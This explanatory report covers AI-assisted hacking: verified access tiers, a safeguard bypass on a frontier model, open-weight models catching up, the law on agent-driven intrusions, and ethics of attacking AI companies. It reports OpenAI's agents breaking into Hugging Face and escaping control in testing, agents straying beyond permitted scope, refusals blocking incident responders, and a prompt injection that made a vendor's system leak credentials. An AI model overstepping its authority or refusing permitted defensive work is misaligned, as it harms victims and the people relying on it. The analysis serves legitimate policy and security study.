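The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access needs background checks on its staff and must provide evidence such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and can withdraw access at any time.

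The lowest tier mainly verifies the applicant's identity. Anthropic doesn't list a qualification or an employer among its requirements for individuals, so an amateur could apply by inventing some security work. But they would have to give their real name to a company that monitors what they do, which should deter most people planning a crime. Defense Access also doesn't cover writing exploits or penetration testing, so someone who lied to get in would still face safeguards.

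An attacker who stole a verified account would avoid the identity check. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to sign up with a physical security key. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. Weekly replacement would have shortened the three weeks that the ShinyHunters attacker had with a stolen key. It would do less against malware that stays on a victim's computer and collects each new login.

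### The US restrictions of June 2026

Determined users have repeatedly got past safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced both models on 9 June. Later that month the US government imposed export controls after someone found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic made the model unavailable to its customers.

The restrictions were brief, and both models were back by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones. When the safeguard failed, Anthropic could withdraw the model, repair its defences and bring it back because it had never given anyone the model's files.

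### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A company's security team might ask a model to write a working exploit for a known flaw to find out whether their own server is at risk. A thief might make the same request, word for word, to use the exploit on someone else's server. A claim to have the owner's permission doesn't distinguish them, because the thief can make it too.

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to make safeguards strong enough to stop most attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. Making a safeguard stronger usually makes it less precise, and vice versa.

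An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests in a day, 1,000 of them from attackers, and its classifier blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the defenders':

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 blocked requests from attackers, and

99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950 blocked requests from defenders.

Defenders' requests would make up 85% of those the classifier blocked, even though it classified far more requests correctly than incorrectly. The provider could loosen it to block only 1% of defenders' requests and 60% of attackers'. Then 990 defenders' requests would be blocked instead of 4,950, but 400 attackers' requests would get through instead of 100.

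Anthropic said at the June launch that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of all sessions on average. Most sessions presumably had nothing to do with security, so the rate for someone who analyses malware all day could be many times higher. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

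### How safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators

Hugging Face had this problem in July, while its security team was working out what OpenAI's agents had done inside its systems. The team wanted to use AI to sort through the log of the agents' actions, which meant sending a model large amounts of real attack code. The commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

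The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own servers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the days they would have expected. The log also contained stolen passwords and keys, and running the model themselves kept these inside the company.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is easier for Hugging Face, which works with open models every day, than for a small manufacturer with one IT employee.

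A company could instead get verified access, but it would have to apply in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, so a company that applied after discovering a similar attack might not get an answer until the intruder had left. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have legitimate requests blocked.

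### Do refusals hurt defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face's case supports a wider argument that broad refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker can lie, buy stolen access or download an open-weight model. The man who broke into 14 companies got around most of the few refusals he received. Defenders usually have to use the software their employer has approved, and during an attack they have little time to find another model.

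One can reply that refusals and bans deter casual users most, and that these are the people AI has newly made dangerous. If an agent refuses one step, an expert can do it by hand, but an amateur who relies on the agent for everything may get stuck and may not even understand what is missing. Someone who is just curious may also give up when a refusal reminds them that hacking is a crime, or when a ban means finding another account, which a professional criminal would treat as a small business expense.

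The evidence for this reply is indirect. Refusals were common in RAND's trial and went mostly to inexperienced players in the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, but neither study shows how many people gave up because of a refusal. A direct test would give some novices a model with safeguards and others the same model without them, then compare how far each group got.

Both arguments may be right, because they concern different attackers. Refusals could stop many amateurs but barely slow professionals, and they could still get in defenders' way. Verified access is a sensible response because it removes some of the obstacles for defenders without making hacking easier for everyone else. But the defenders with the least time and money are the least likely to have applied.

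### What open-weight models undo

Everything described so far depends on the provider controlling the model. Once a developer publishes a model's files, it can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and it can't take the model back. The refusals trained into the model remain at first, but AISI says people with the files can often remove them easily.

How much this weakens the safeguards on closed models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

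Another July test suggested that open-weight models might struggle to match the jump that closed models had made in April. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose general ability had impressed many people. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

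Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that gap within months. Moonshot released it in October and published its files in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the two models did about equally well on three new practice networks with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. Neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the open-weight model was four months behind when it was released and five months behind when it could be downloaded.

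*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks, and that each successful attack cost about $42. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity and limited it to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well in AISI's tests.

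The result is also evidence about whether an amateur could repeat the attack on Hugging Face. An open-weight model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model involved in the attack, probably exists already, because Mythos 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests of long attacks. Amateurs may still be unable to get a model as capable as the unreleased prototype that did most of the hacking.

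Open-weight models don't remove every obstacle. Someone without the hardware to run a large model can rent it cheaply from a hosting company, but the host can watch its customers and ban them, much as Anthropic can. Users also need to know how to set up an agent and point it at a network, as AISI's researchers did, though free tools such as Artex now do some of that work.

Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay attackers. Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026, so if the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should match it between March and June 2027. The delay is valuable if defenders use the stronger models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good, as large software companies have been doing since April. Organisations that take a year to install a fix gain little from the delay.

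People disagree about whether developers should publish such capable models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face's own investigation is good evidence for Delangue's argument, but the company has far more technical skill than a hospital. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models. As of August, it reportedly didn't cover open models, which nobody can withdraw if publishing them turns out to be a mistake.

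## The law on attacking companies with AI-written code

How an intruder got in mostly doesn't matter in criminal law. Someone who enters a company's network with an exploit from an AI model commits the same offence as someone who wrote the exploit or guessed a password. Prosecutors have to prove that the intruder lacked authorisation, meaning permission from a person entitled to give it. They also have to prove a guilty state of mind, usually that the intruder meant to get in and knew there was no permission. AI rarely affects authorisation, but it complicates intent, because a person who gives an agent a vague instruction may not know what it will do.

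### The main laws

| Law | Basic access offence | Longest prison sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit or to further another crime, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Causing a computer to do something in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised | 2 years |
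| EU directive of 2013 | Intentionally accessing a system without right by getting past a security measure | Set by each country, but at least 2 years |
| Japan's unauthorised access law | Getting past access controls over a network, for example with someone else's password | 3 years |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Its basic offence covers any computer connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lists two other relevant offences: accessing a computer with intent to defraud, and knowingly sending code with intent to cause damage. The second carries up to ten years in prison if the harm is serious enough. Anyone who copied a developer's model files could also face charges of stealing trade secrets.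 Victims can sue an intruder for damage or loss, generally if the losses reach $5,000 within a year.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI, including agents, to break into computers. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, was allowed to search a licence-plate database only for police work, but he searched it for another purpose. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Lawyers call this the "gates-up-or-down" test because it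 covers only whether a person may enter an area, not why they entered it. Lawfare points to a footnote in the ruling suggesting that the test might depend on authentication, such as a password check.

Under this test, an employee probably commits the access offence by using a colleague's password to reach training code, but probably not by leaking code that their own login lets them open, though the leak may break their contract and trade secret law. The Discord group that reached Claude Mythos Preview would be a harder case, because a guessed web address with no login behind it might count as an open gate, but a contractor's permission to use a model doesn't extend to the contractor's friends.

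Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the maximum sentence for unauthorised access to a computer is two years in prison, or five if the intruder also means to commit a serious crime such as theft. The maximum is ten years for disrupting a computer, 14 for causing or risking serious damage to a country's economy or environment, and life for endangering lives or national security. The Act applies if either the attacker or the target is in the UK, so a teenager in Leeds who attacks a company in San Francisco can break both countries' laws. The latest changes to these offences, in February 2023, affected only sentencing in magistrates' courts.

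The EU directive sets out what member states' criminal codes must contain, so a French or German prosecutor charges a hacker under national law. Countries may leave out minor cases, but they must set higher maximum sentences for attacks that disrupt systems and cause serious damage. According to the directive's preamble, people who didn't know their access was unauthorised should not be criminally liable.

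Japan's law dates from 1999 and also punishes people who obtain someone else's password to use it without permission. In June 2025, Japan merged its two kinds of imprisonment into one, which changed the name of the penalty but not the three-year maximum. Japan's Penal Code separately bans creating malicious programs to run on other people's computers.

### When an agent does the hacking

Suppose an amateur tells an agent to "test" a company, and the agent breaks in using code the amateur can't read. Not understanding the code is no defence. Under the UK Act, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform "any function" intending to gain access they know is unauthorised. They don't have to be seeking any particular program or data. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that this covers a hacker with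 no clear idea of what they will find. Calling the attack a test is no defence either, because only someone who controls the system can give permission.

The amateur has a better defence if they honestly thought the agent would only look for mistakes on the company's public pages, because they would not have intended to gain access to anything private. According to the guidance, the basic UK offence requires actual knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and recklessness (taking an unreasonable risk of unauthorised access) is not enough. The saved conversation would probably settle what the person believed, since someone who asked for customers' passwords could hardly claim to have wanted a check of the home page. The defence also weakens once the agent reports that it is inside, as Claude did in the OALABS case, because a user who then tells it to continue knows what is happening.

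An agent may also go further than its user wanted. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that an agent can exceed its authority by pursuing its goal, without any malicious purpose. In the penetration-testing trial, most of the professionals who had an agent strayed off limits in this way. On a real network, a tester who doesn't notice this lacks the knowledge that the basic UK offence requires, but one who notices and lets the agent continue has a much weaker defence.

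The law is stricter about damage. A person who knows they have no permission commits the UK disruption offence even if they are only reckless about whether a computer will stop working. Under the Act, causing someone or something else to do an act also counts as doing it. Someone who sends an agent into a company's server to copy files, knowing it might crash the server, could therefore face up to ten years in prison even if they didn't want it to crash.

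In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the defendant's self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. A US appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he hadn't intended the damage. Under that reasoning, an attacker who chooses a victim for an AI agent can't avoid liability by saying that the agent did more harm than expected. The case is a weaker precedent against a user who never wanted a break-in, because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers.

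Someone who uses an AI agent to attack a stranger's server could not rely on a British case from the 1990s in which two police officers asked a computer operator to look up information that they wanted for private reasons. A court decided that the officers had not committed the access offence, and the House of Lords later explained that the operator had authority to answer requests made in the proper form. An agent attacking a stranger's server has no authority to access it.

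### Code that nobody runs

In the UK, a person can commit an offence before attacking anyone. The Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make or obtain a program with the intention of using it for hacking, with a maximum sentence of two years. Asking a model to write an exploit would presumably count as making or obtaining one. The prosecution has to prove the intention, and the Crown Prosecution Service says that possession alone is not an offence. A student who has a model write an exploit for their own practice machine commits no crime. But if someone names a company in the request and says they want its customer data, the request is evidence of their intention.

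Supplying a program is also a crime if the supplier believes, rather than merely suspects, that it is likely to be used for hacking. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the program has widespread legitimate uses, and whether the supplier gave it to a vetted group of professionals or posted it openly. By these criteria, a person who shares a tool like Artex in a chat group full of criminals is at greater risk of prosecution than a company selling a general chatbot to millions of people.

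The EU directive likewise requires countries to punish people who make or obtain hacking tools with criminal intent. A Japanese court used a similar rule to convict the man from Kawasaki who wrote ransomware with AI. The CFAA has no general offence of writing attack code, but US prosecutors can charge attempts and conspiracies. Whether they can charge someone therefore depends on what the person did beyond getting the code. A failed attack on a company is an attempt, but just keeping the code probably isn't.

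### Offenders under 18

A hacker's youth affects whether prosecutors bring charges and what sentence follows, but it doesn't by itself excuse the crime. Children can be criminally responsible from the age of 10 in England and Wales and from 14 in Japan. The sixth grader whom Japanese authorities suspect of involvement in the Kaikatsu Club attack was therefore too young to be punished under the Penal Code, though the older suspects were not.

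The Crown Prosecution Service notes that people under 18 can make up a disproportionate share of suspects in hacking cases, and tells prosecutors to weigh a suspect's age, maturity and mental health. A serious offence can still lead to custody. In *R v Mudd*, the offender was between 16 and 18 when he built a program for knocking websites offline and rented it to others. The program was used in about 1.7 million attacks. Psychological reports indicated that he was autistic. The judge sentenced him to two years in a young offender institution, and the Court of Appeal reduced this to 21 months.

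### Breaking an AI provider's rules

An amateur who uses a chatbot for hacking usually also breaks the provider's terms of use. The provider can ban the account, but breaking a contract is seldom a computer crime in itself. *Van Buren* gives some support for this view, and the US Justice Department went further in 2022. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department will generally not prosecute someone only for exceeding the access that a contract allows.

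Using a stolen API key is different, because the thief has no permission to use the account at all. The CFAA also bans trafficking in passwords and similar information, and that ban probably covers brokers who sell stolen keys for AI services.

The law on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, is less clear. Albert, Penney and Kumar discuss the legal uncertainty for people who test AI systems this way in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* Under the gates test, a customer who gets a model to answer a request it had refused has arguably only received an answer from a service they were allowed to use, but a person who tricks a model into revealing another customer's files has obtained off-limits data. The criminal who planted instructions that made an AI vendor's system disclose its credentials is much closer to the second case.

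### Permission and good-faith research

The safest lawful way to attack a company is to get written permission first. A useful agreement names the systems, methods and dates, and comes from someone with authority over the systems. Permission from one company doesn't cover its suppliers. The verified access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer isn't permission either, because only a target's owner can consent to an attack on it.

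Many companies give anyone who follows their published rules permission in advance to test their systems. A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how to look for flaws and report them without facing legal action, and a bug bounty also pays for useful reports. These programmes are the most realistic way for an amateur to get permission. However, an AI agent may still attack a system that the rules exclude, so someone who can't tell what the agent is attacking can't be sure of staying within the rules.

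A researcher without permission has less protection. In 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). To qualify, according to Legal News, the person must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer.

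The policy doesn't require a job or qualification, so it can cover amateurs. But a person who lets an agent run code they don't understand would struggle to show that they had designed the test to avoid harm. The policy also doesn't change the law. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reports that legal experts warn that defendants can't rely on the policy in court and that companies can still sue.

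The UK has been planning a legal defence that security researchers could use in court. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to protect people who responsibly find and report flaws, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. The government included the reform in its National Security Bill in May 2026. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the proposals, that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They would not be allowed to confirm that the flaw was real, although companies often ask for proof before they act.

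Only British citizens with a particular accreditation would qualify for the defence, which would exclude amateurs. About 300 people held the accreditation, or 0.4% of the UK's security workforce. The government's adviser Jen Ellis argued that such a rule would "criminalise the individual, not the act." Researchers would also have to carry out tests personally, and the proposals didn't address whether tests by an AI agent would count, so the defence might not cover an accredited professional who used one.

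People who test AI systems have asked for similar protection. Albert and colleagues describe a working paper in which 23 AI experts called for legal and technical safeguards for good-faith evaluation, arguing that researchers can't be sure how the CFAA applies to services such as ChatGPT. The Justice Department's policy helps some of these researchers, but many of the failures they look for, such as a model giving dangerous advice, are not ordinary security flaws.

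### Good motives and political aims

A hacker who thinks AI companies are dangerous may say that breaking into one was in the public interest. None of the basic access offences includes an exception for this. Intent is separate from motive, so a person who means to enter a system without permission has the required intent whether they want money, publicity or a safer world.

A hacker's helpful or political aim can reduce the punishment, though a judge may give more weight to deterrence. At 26, Glen Mangham got into Facebook's computers and altered several of its programs, which cost the company $200,000 to deal with. He said he had wanted to help Facebook improve its security. He pleaded guilty to three offences under the Computer Misuse Act and received an eight-month sentence. On appeal, the court listed motive and benefit among the factors that affect a sentence, along with planning, persistence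 and harm to privacy. Another young man received two years for attacks whose targets included the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, and the Court of Appeal refused to shorten the sentence.

Some defendants argue necessity, which excuses a crime that a person had to commit to prevent a greater harm. The defence usually requires an imminent danger, no lawful alternative and good reason to think the crime would prevent the harm. Someone worried about AI has lawful alternatives, such as going to the press, a regulator, a court or Parliament. They would also have to explain how stealing files or taking a website offline would stop a company from building a dangerous model.

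US law is especially unfavourable to a necessity defence in California, where several of the largest AI developers are based. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court that covers the state ruled against protesters who had obstructed a tax office to oppose US policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity is never a defence for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the object of the protest. Hacking an AI company to oppose its products would be indirect in this sense, because the hacker is not protesting against the law on hacking.

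### When a developer's own model breaks in

Unlike a person who tells an agent to attack a company, OpenAI's staff didn't choose the victim when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI broke the law. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) said in July that it was too early to tell. In early August, Cohen and colleagues noted that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

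The case for liability relies partly on a CFAA offence that mentions recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI took a known risk by giving a capable model a hacking task, removing its safeguards and leaving it an outside connection. The case also draws on *Morris* and on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 case about a remote software update that unexpectedly damaged a car. The *Bowen* court accepted that the owner had adequately alleged intent by the manufacturer.

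The blogger seldo replies most directly, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, that the recklessness offence still requires intentional access, and only the resulting damage may be reckless. This reading fits the statute's wording and explains why the two precedents are of limited help. Morris meant his program to enter other computers and Porsche meant its update to reach the car, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

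One way around the problem is to attribute the agents' intent to OpenAI, but Seldo objects that saying the model had criminal intent comes close to treating it as a legal person. A prosecutor could instead try to prove that someone at OpenAI knew what was happening and let it continue. Timing would then matter, because the warning signs of May and early July don't prove that anyone at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face. US courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, but carelessness isn't enough.

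The evidence against Anthropic looks weaker still, at least for the incidents it disclosed in July, because the company apparently believed its tests were offline. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record their risk assessments before reducing any safeguards, because those records can help rebut a charge of recklessness.

The same difficulty over knowledge would arise under UK law. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the 1990 Act and asks whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm to computers. Such an offence would let prosecutors judge a developer by its precautions, without having to show that anyone wanted a break-in.

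Two lawsuits in California are testing other legal approaches. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on the state's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone to access it. The suit also cites a law in force since January that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

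The January law removes one defense, but LASST may still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST, so the court may have to decide whether a group that was not the victim can use the law. The suit's main aim is to have the court stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

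California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, largely avoids the question of who intended the hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about how safely it tested its models. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims concern OpenAI's precautions and public statements, which are easier to investigate than the intentions of several hundred agents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer faces.

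The state wants an injunction, the return of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it instead counted a million users as having been misled, the penalty would be

1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion.

The injunction could matter more than either sum, because it could restrict how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI has yet to answer the complaint's allegations in court, and no court has ruled on liability in either lawsuit. No criminal charges against OpenAI over the break-in were publicly known by early December 2026.

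## The ethics of attacking AI companies

A hacker's reasons mostly matter in law only at sentencing, but they are central to judging whether an attack was ethical. A thief, a curious student, someone who wants to expose weak security and a campaigner who wants to slow AI development could all copy the same files from the same company, and only the thief's case is ethically simple.

### Profit and curiosity

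Hacking for profit takes money, data or computing power from people who haven't agreed to give it, and disliking the victim doesn't change that. The victim may be a customer rather than the AI company, because the customer usually pays when a criminal uses a stolen API key.

Curious hackers have argued that looking around without causing damage adds to public knowledge about security, and that information should be free. Himma (2006), in *Hacking as Politically Motivated Digital Civil Disobedience*, replies that they could learn as much by hacking one another or working for a software company, and that the computer still belongs to someone else even if an intrusion produces knowledge. Himma also argues that if all information should be free, people would have no right to keep their social security numbers private.

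Amateurs who want to practice hacking have plenty of practice systems to attack instead of AI companies. Even a harmless intrusion is expensive for the victim, who has to investigate before knowing that it was harmless. Glen Mangham said he wanted to help Facebook, but his intrusion cost the company $200,000.

### Breaking in to prove a point

Someone who exposes weak security can at least claim to be protecting the company's users. Security researchers have argued for decades about how to disclose flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the two main positions. Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw to force the people responsible to act. Supporters of coordinated disclosure tell the company privately, allow time for a fix and then publish.

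Both positions are about when to publish a flaw, and neither requires taking anyone's data. A researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw in downloaded software on their own computer. This is harder with an AI service that runs only on the company's machines, but many companies allow limited testing under published rules. If a company ignores a careful report, the researcher can warn the public without going further into its systems.

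The hackers who attacked Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, published the names of its registered users, supposedly to denounce its weak privacy protections. Delmas (2018), in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*, accepts that exposing security flaws can be a worthy goal but points out that revealing the users' identities did nothing to serve it. An intruder who published an AI company's customer conversations would harm the same people whose privacy the company had failed to protect.

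Breaking in without permission also proves little that an authorized test can't. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, which demonstrated the weakness at least as well as a criminal attack could have.

Even lawful vulnerability reports can do harm if the sender can't check them. Happe and colleagues describe how curl's maintainers stopped paying for reports in early 2026 because poor AI-generated ones had overwhelmed them. The share of reports that described a real flaw had fallen from about 15% to 5% in 2025, though the quality later improved greatly. An amateur who uses AI to look for flaws should confirm that a flaw is real before reporting it.

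### Hacktivism and civil disobedience

Hacktivists often compare themselves to the civil rights protesters who sat at segregated lunch counters in the 1960s. Manion and Goodrum made an early version of this comparison in *Terrorism and Civil Disobedience*, which described "virtual sit-ins" against the websites of governments, companies or individuals that protesters blame for violating people's rights. The argument is that if a sit-in can be justified, so can its digital equivalent.

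Himma accepts that some hacktivism might be justified but sets strict conditions. He defines civil disobedience as openly and knowingly breaking the law, without violence, to protest against an injustice. In a democracy, five things count in its favour:

- The protesters act openly, from proper motives, and accept responsibility.
- Reasonable people in the community consider their position at least plausible.
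- They have thought through their reasons for the position and the act.
- The act does no significant damage to innocent third parties.
- It is likely to advance public debate.

Himma holds that an attack is justified only if the attackers accept responsibility for it and spare third parties. Signing it with a group's name isn't enough to accept responsibility, since terrorists do that too. The lunch-counter protesters accepted responsibility by staying until the police came. A secret break-in at an AI company doesn't meet this condition, however good its cause.

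Delmas thinks Himma's test is unfair to hacktivists. The internet has no public pavement outside a company's website, so online protesters may have to trespass to be heard. She also argues that people needn't show the usual respect for authority online, where private companies control much of what anyone can say. Her objection is weaker when the target is an AI company, because protesters already stand outside AI companies' offices.

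Delmas nevertheless agrees that most hacktivism isn't civil disobedience. She would probably class an attack meant to stop an AI company as digital vigilantism, in which people who don't answer to the state break the law to prevent or punish what they see as wrongdoing. She thinks this is usually wrong but might be justified if it doesn't endanger or unjustifiably intimidate particular people, the target really is doing wrong, and the authorities can be expected to do nothing.

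### The argument from preventing catastrophe

A hacker who thinks an AI company could cause a catastrophe has a better argument than the comparison with sit-ins. If someone is about to kill a stranger, a passer-by may use force to stop them and needn't wait for the police. Bellaby (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Hacking Operations*, extends this right of defence to political hacking. Neither he nor the other philosophers were writing about AI companies, but their conditions suggest the following argument:

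1. The company's work gravely threatens other people.
2. The state has negligently failed to protect them, and lawful means of stopping the company have failed.
3. The attack would do less harm than it prevents, and the harm would fall on those responsible.
4. The attack has a reasonable chance of preventing the threat.
5. Therefore, the attack is justified.

Bellaby doesn't list the chance of success separately, but he requires hackers to weigh an attack's benefits against its harms, and an attack that can't work has no benefits.

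Bellaby says that a distant threat can justify milder kinds of defence, such as financial or reputational harm, though not killing. He includes threats to people's privacy, liberty and ability to make their own decisions, as well as to their lives. By this reasoning, a hacker wouldn't have to show that an AI system was about to kill someone.

### Is the threat grave enough?

If an AI company really were about to cause a disaster, few people would object to someone disabling its computers, but it is hard to know when that is the case. Himma discusses Paul Hill, who murdered a doctor who performed abortions and claimed to be defending unborn children. Hill appealed to the widely accepted principle that one may use force to protect an innocent person from a killer. Himma replies that reasonable people disagree deeply about whether a fetus is a person, so Hill didn't have good enough grounds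 for applying the principle, even if his belief was true.

Reasonable people also disagree about whether today's AI companies are likely to cause a catastrophe. By Himma's reasoning, people who think a catastrophe is likely may campaign, protest and try to change the law, but they must not act on that belief by seriously harming others.

People with opposite beliefs about AI could both argue that this standard is too cautious. Even a 5% chance of killing millions of people is a grave threat, and by the time everyone agrees about a new kind of danger, it may be too late. But someone who thinks that AI will soon cure cancer could use the same reasoning to argue that a pause would lead to millions of deaths, and hack the groups campaigning for one. A principle that permits both attacks would lead to a great deal of hacking without resolving the disagreement about AI.

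Bellaby's example of an attack on a company with a risky technology also counts against the hacker. Environmental activists shut down websites belonging to the French nuclear company Areva because it planned to build a power station. They asked how a company that couldn't secure its website could secure a nuclear plant. Bellaby condemns the attack, arguing that it expressed the hackers' personal politics and that no threat to anyone's vital interests justified it. Someone worried about AI would say that AI is more dangerous than a nuclear plant, but would need evidence that persuades people outside their own circle.

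### Have lawful means failed?

Bellaby distinguishes a state that makes mistakes from one that is negligent, and argues that hackers may step in only when the state is itself the threat, can't prevent the harm, or won't act despite clear evidence. Disagreeing with a decision the state reached properly isn't enough.

Stop AI, a protest group that blocks entrances to AI companies' offices, has argued that the normal channels aren't working. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* cites a September 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, and complains that OpenAI and the US government disregard the will of the people. But the post also admits that answering a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably don't feel strongly yet. If so, the problem is more that campaigners haven't yet created a determined majority than that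 one is being ignored.

By December 2026 the authorities also appear to be acting. California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and a non-profit has asked a court to stop the company's agents from hacking again. A critic could fairly answer that lawsuits take years while new models appear every few months. That delay is a reason to ask a court for an urgent order or to press for faster laws. It would help satisfy Bellaby's condition only if the evidence of danger were clear and the government still refused to act on it.

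### Would the attack do more good than harm?

Whether it is ethical to attack an AI company depends on the kind of attack. Briefly replacing a company's home page with a protest message does little damage but also does little to stop the company. Shutting down a widely used AI service would harm people who had no part in the company's decisions, including some who may depend on the service for their work. Himma notes that a digital protest can affect far more people than a blocked road. The company's losses can also lead to higher prices for customers and redundancies among employees.

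Leaking customers' data is worse. When San Francisco's BART rail system cut off phone service to disrupt a protest, the hacker collective Anonymous attacked its website and published information about 2,400 passengers. Bellaby thinks some response was justified but condemns publishing the passengers' information, because they had done nothing wrong. The same objection applies to the hacktivist who made Europeans' political affiliations searchable.

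Stealing a model could increase the danger that the thief wanted to prevent. An idealistic thief may be less able to protect the files than the company was, and a criminal gang or a hostile government could then steal them. As with an open-weight model, nobody could take the copies back. The company would also keep its own copy, so the theft would only increase the number of people who have the model.

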